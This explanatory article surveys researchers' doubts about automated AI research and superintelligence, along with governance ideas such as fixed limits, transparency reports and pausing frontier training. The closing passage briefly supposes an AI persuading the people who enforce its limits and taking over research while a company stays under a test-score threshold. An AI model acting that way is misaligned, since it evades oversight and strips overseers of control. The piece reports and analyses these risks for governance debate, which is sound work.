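Many researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. In the Cybernews poll, 52% said that even AI at the level of a well-trained person would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% thought current methods were enough. In 16 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers doubted that growth would be explosive, for reasons such as shortages of computing power or data.

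One doctoral student said research might be especially hard to automate because even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell beforehand which ideas will be valuable. Most ideas are mediocre, and a few are extremely valuable. AI models tend to learn what is typical, so they might produce thousands of sensible ideas and miss an extremely valuable one.

Wang responds to this kind of doubt by pointing to a recent result in mathematics. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found, with Anthropic's Claude, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. Wang argues that AI research is much less demanding than this. But mathematicians can check a finished proof, while a new way of training AI may need an expensive experiment to show whether it works. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

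In interviews, Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff may know more, because they have seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who already expect automated research may also be more likely to join these companies, which have a reason to impress investors. Academics risk looking like cranks if they talk about an intelligence explosion. The interviews can't show which explanation matters most.

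If these sceptics are right, the ten owners have more time to prepare, or may never own a superintelligence. They could still have trouble with weaker systems, as OpenAI did in 2026, but could probably switch them off.

Other sceptics think the danger lies in people and institutions. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the real threat is "the technofascists" who control the technology. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agrees with much of Wang's warning but wants democratic governments to decide what happens next. He would stop the training of new frontier models and negotiate an agreement with China. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop.

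This view fits the summer of 2026 well, when OpenAI's staff misread warnings or failed to pass them on. Better institutions could have prevented much of the harm without smarter people. Such institutions would help less if nobody could understand what the AI was doing, because inspectors and courts would have the same difficulty as the owners.

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed suggested fixed limits that, if crossed, would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One called such limits "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed limit allows no exceptions for an AI to argue for, though the AI might persuade the people who enforce it. Another researcher warned that the more precisely a limit is defined, the less closely it matches the danger. For example, a company could stay below a maximum test score while its AI took over more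 and more of the research. Five of the researchers preferred transparency, such as making companies report how far they had automated their work, but somebody would still have to act on the reports.
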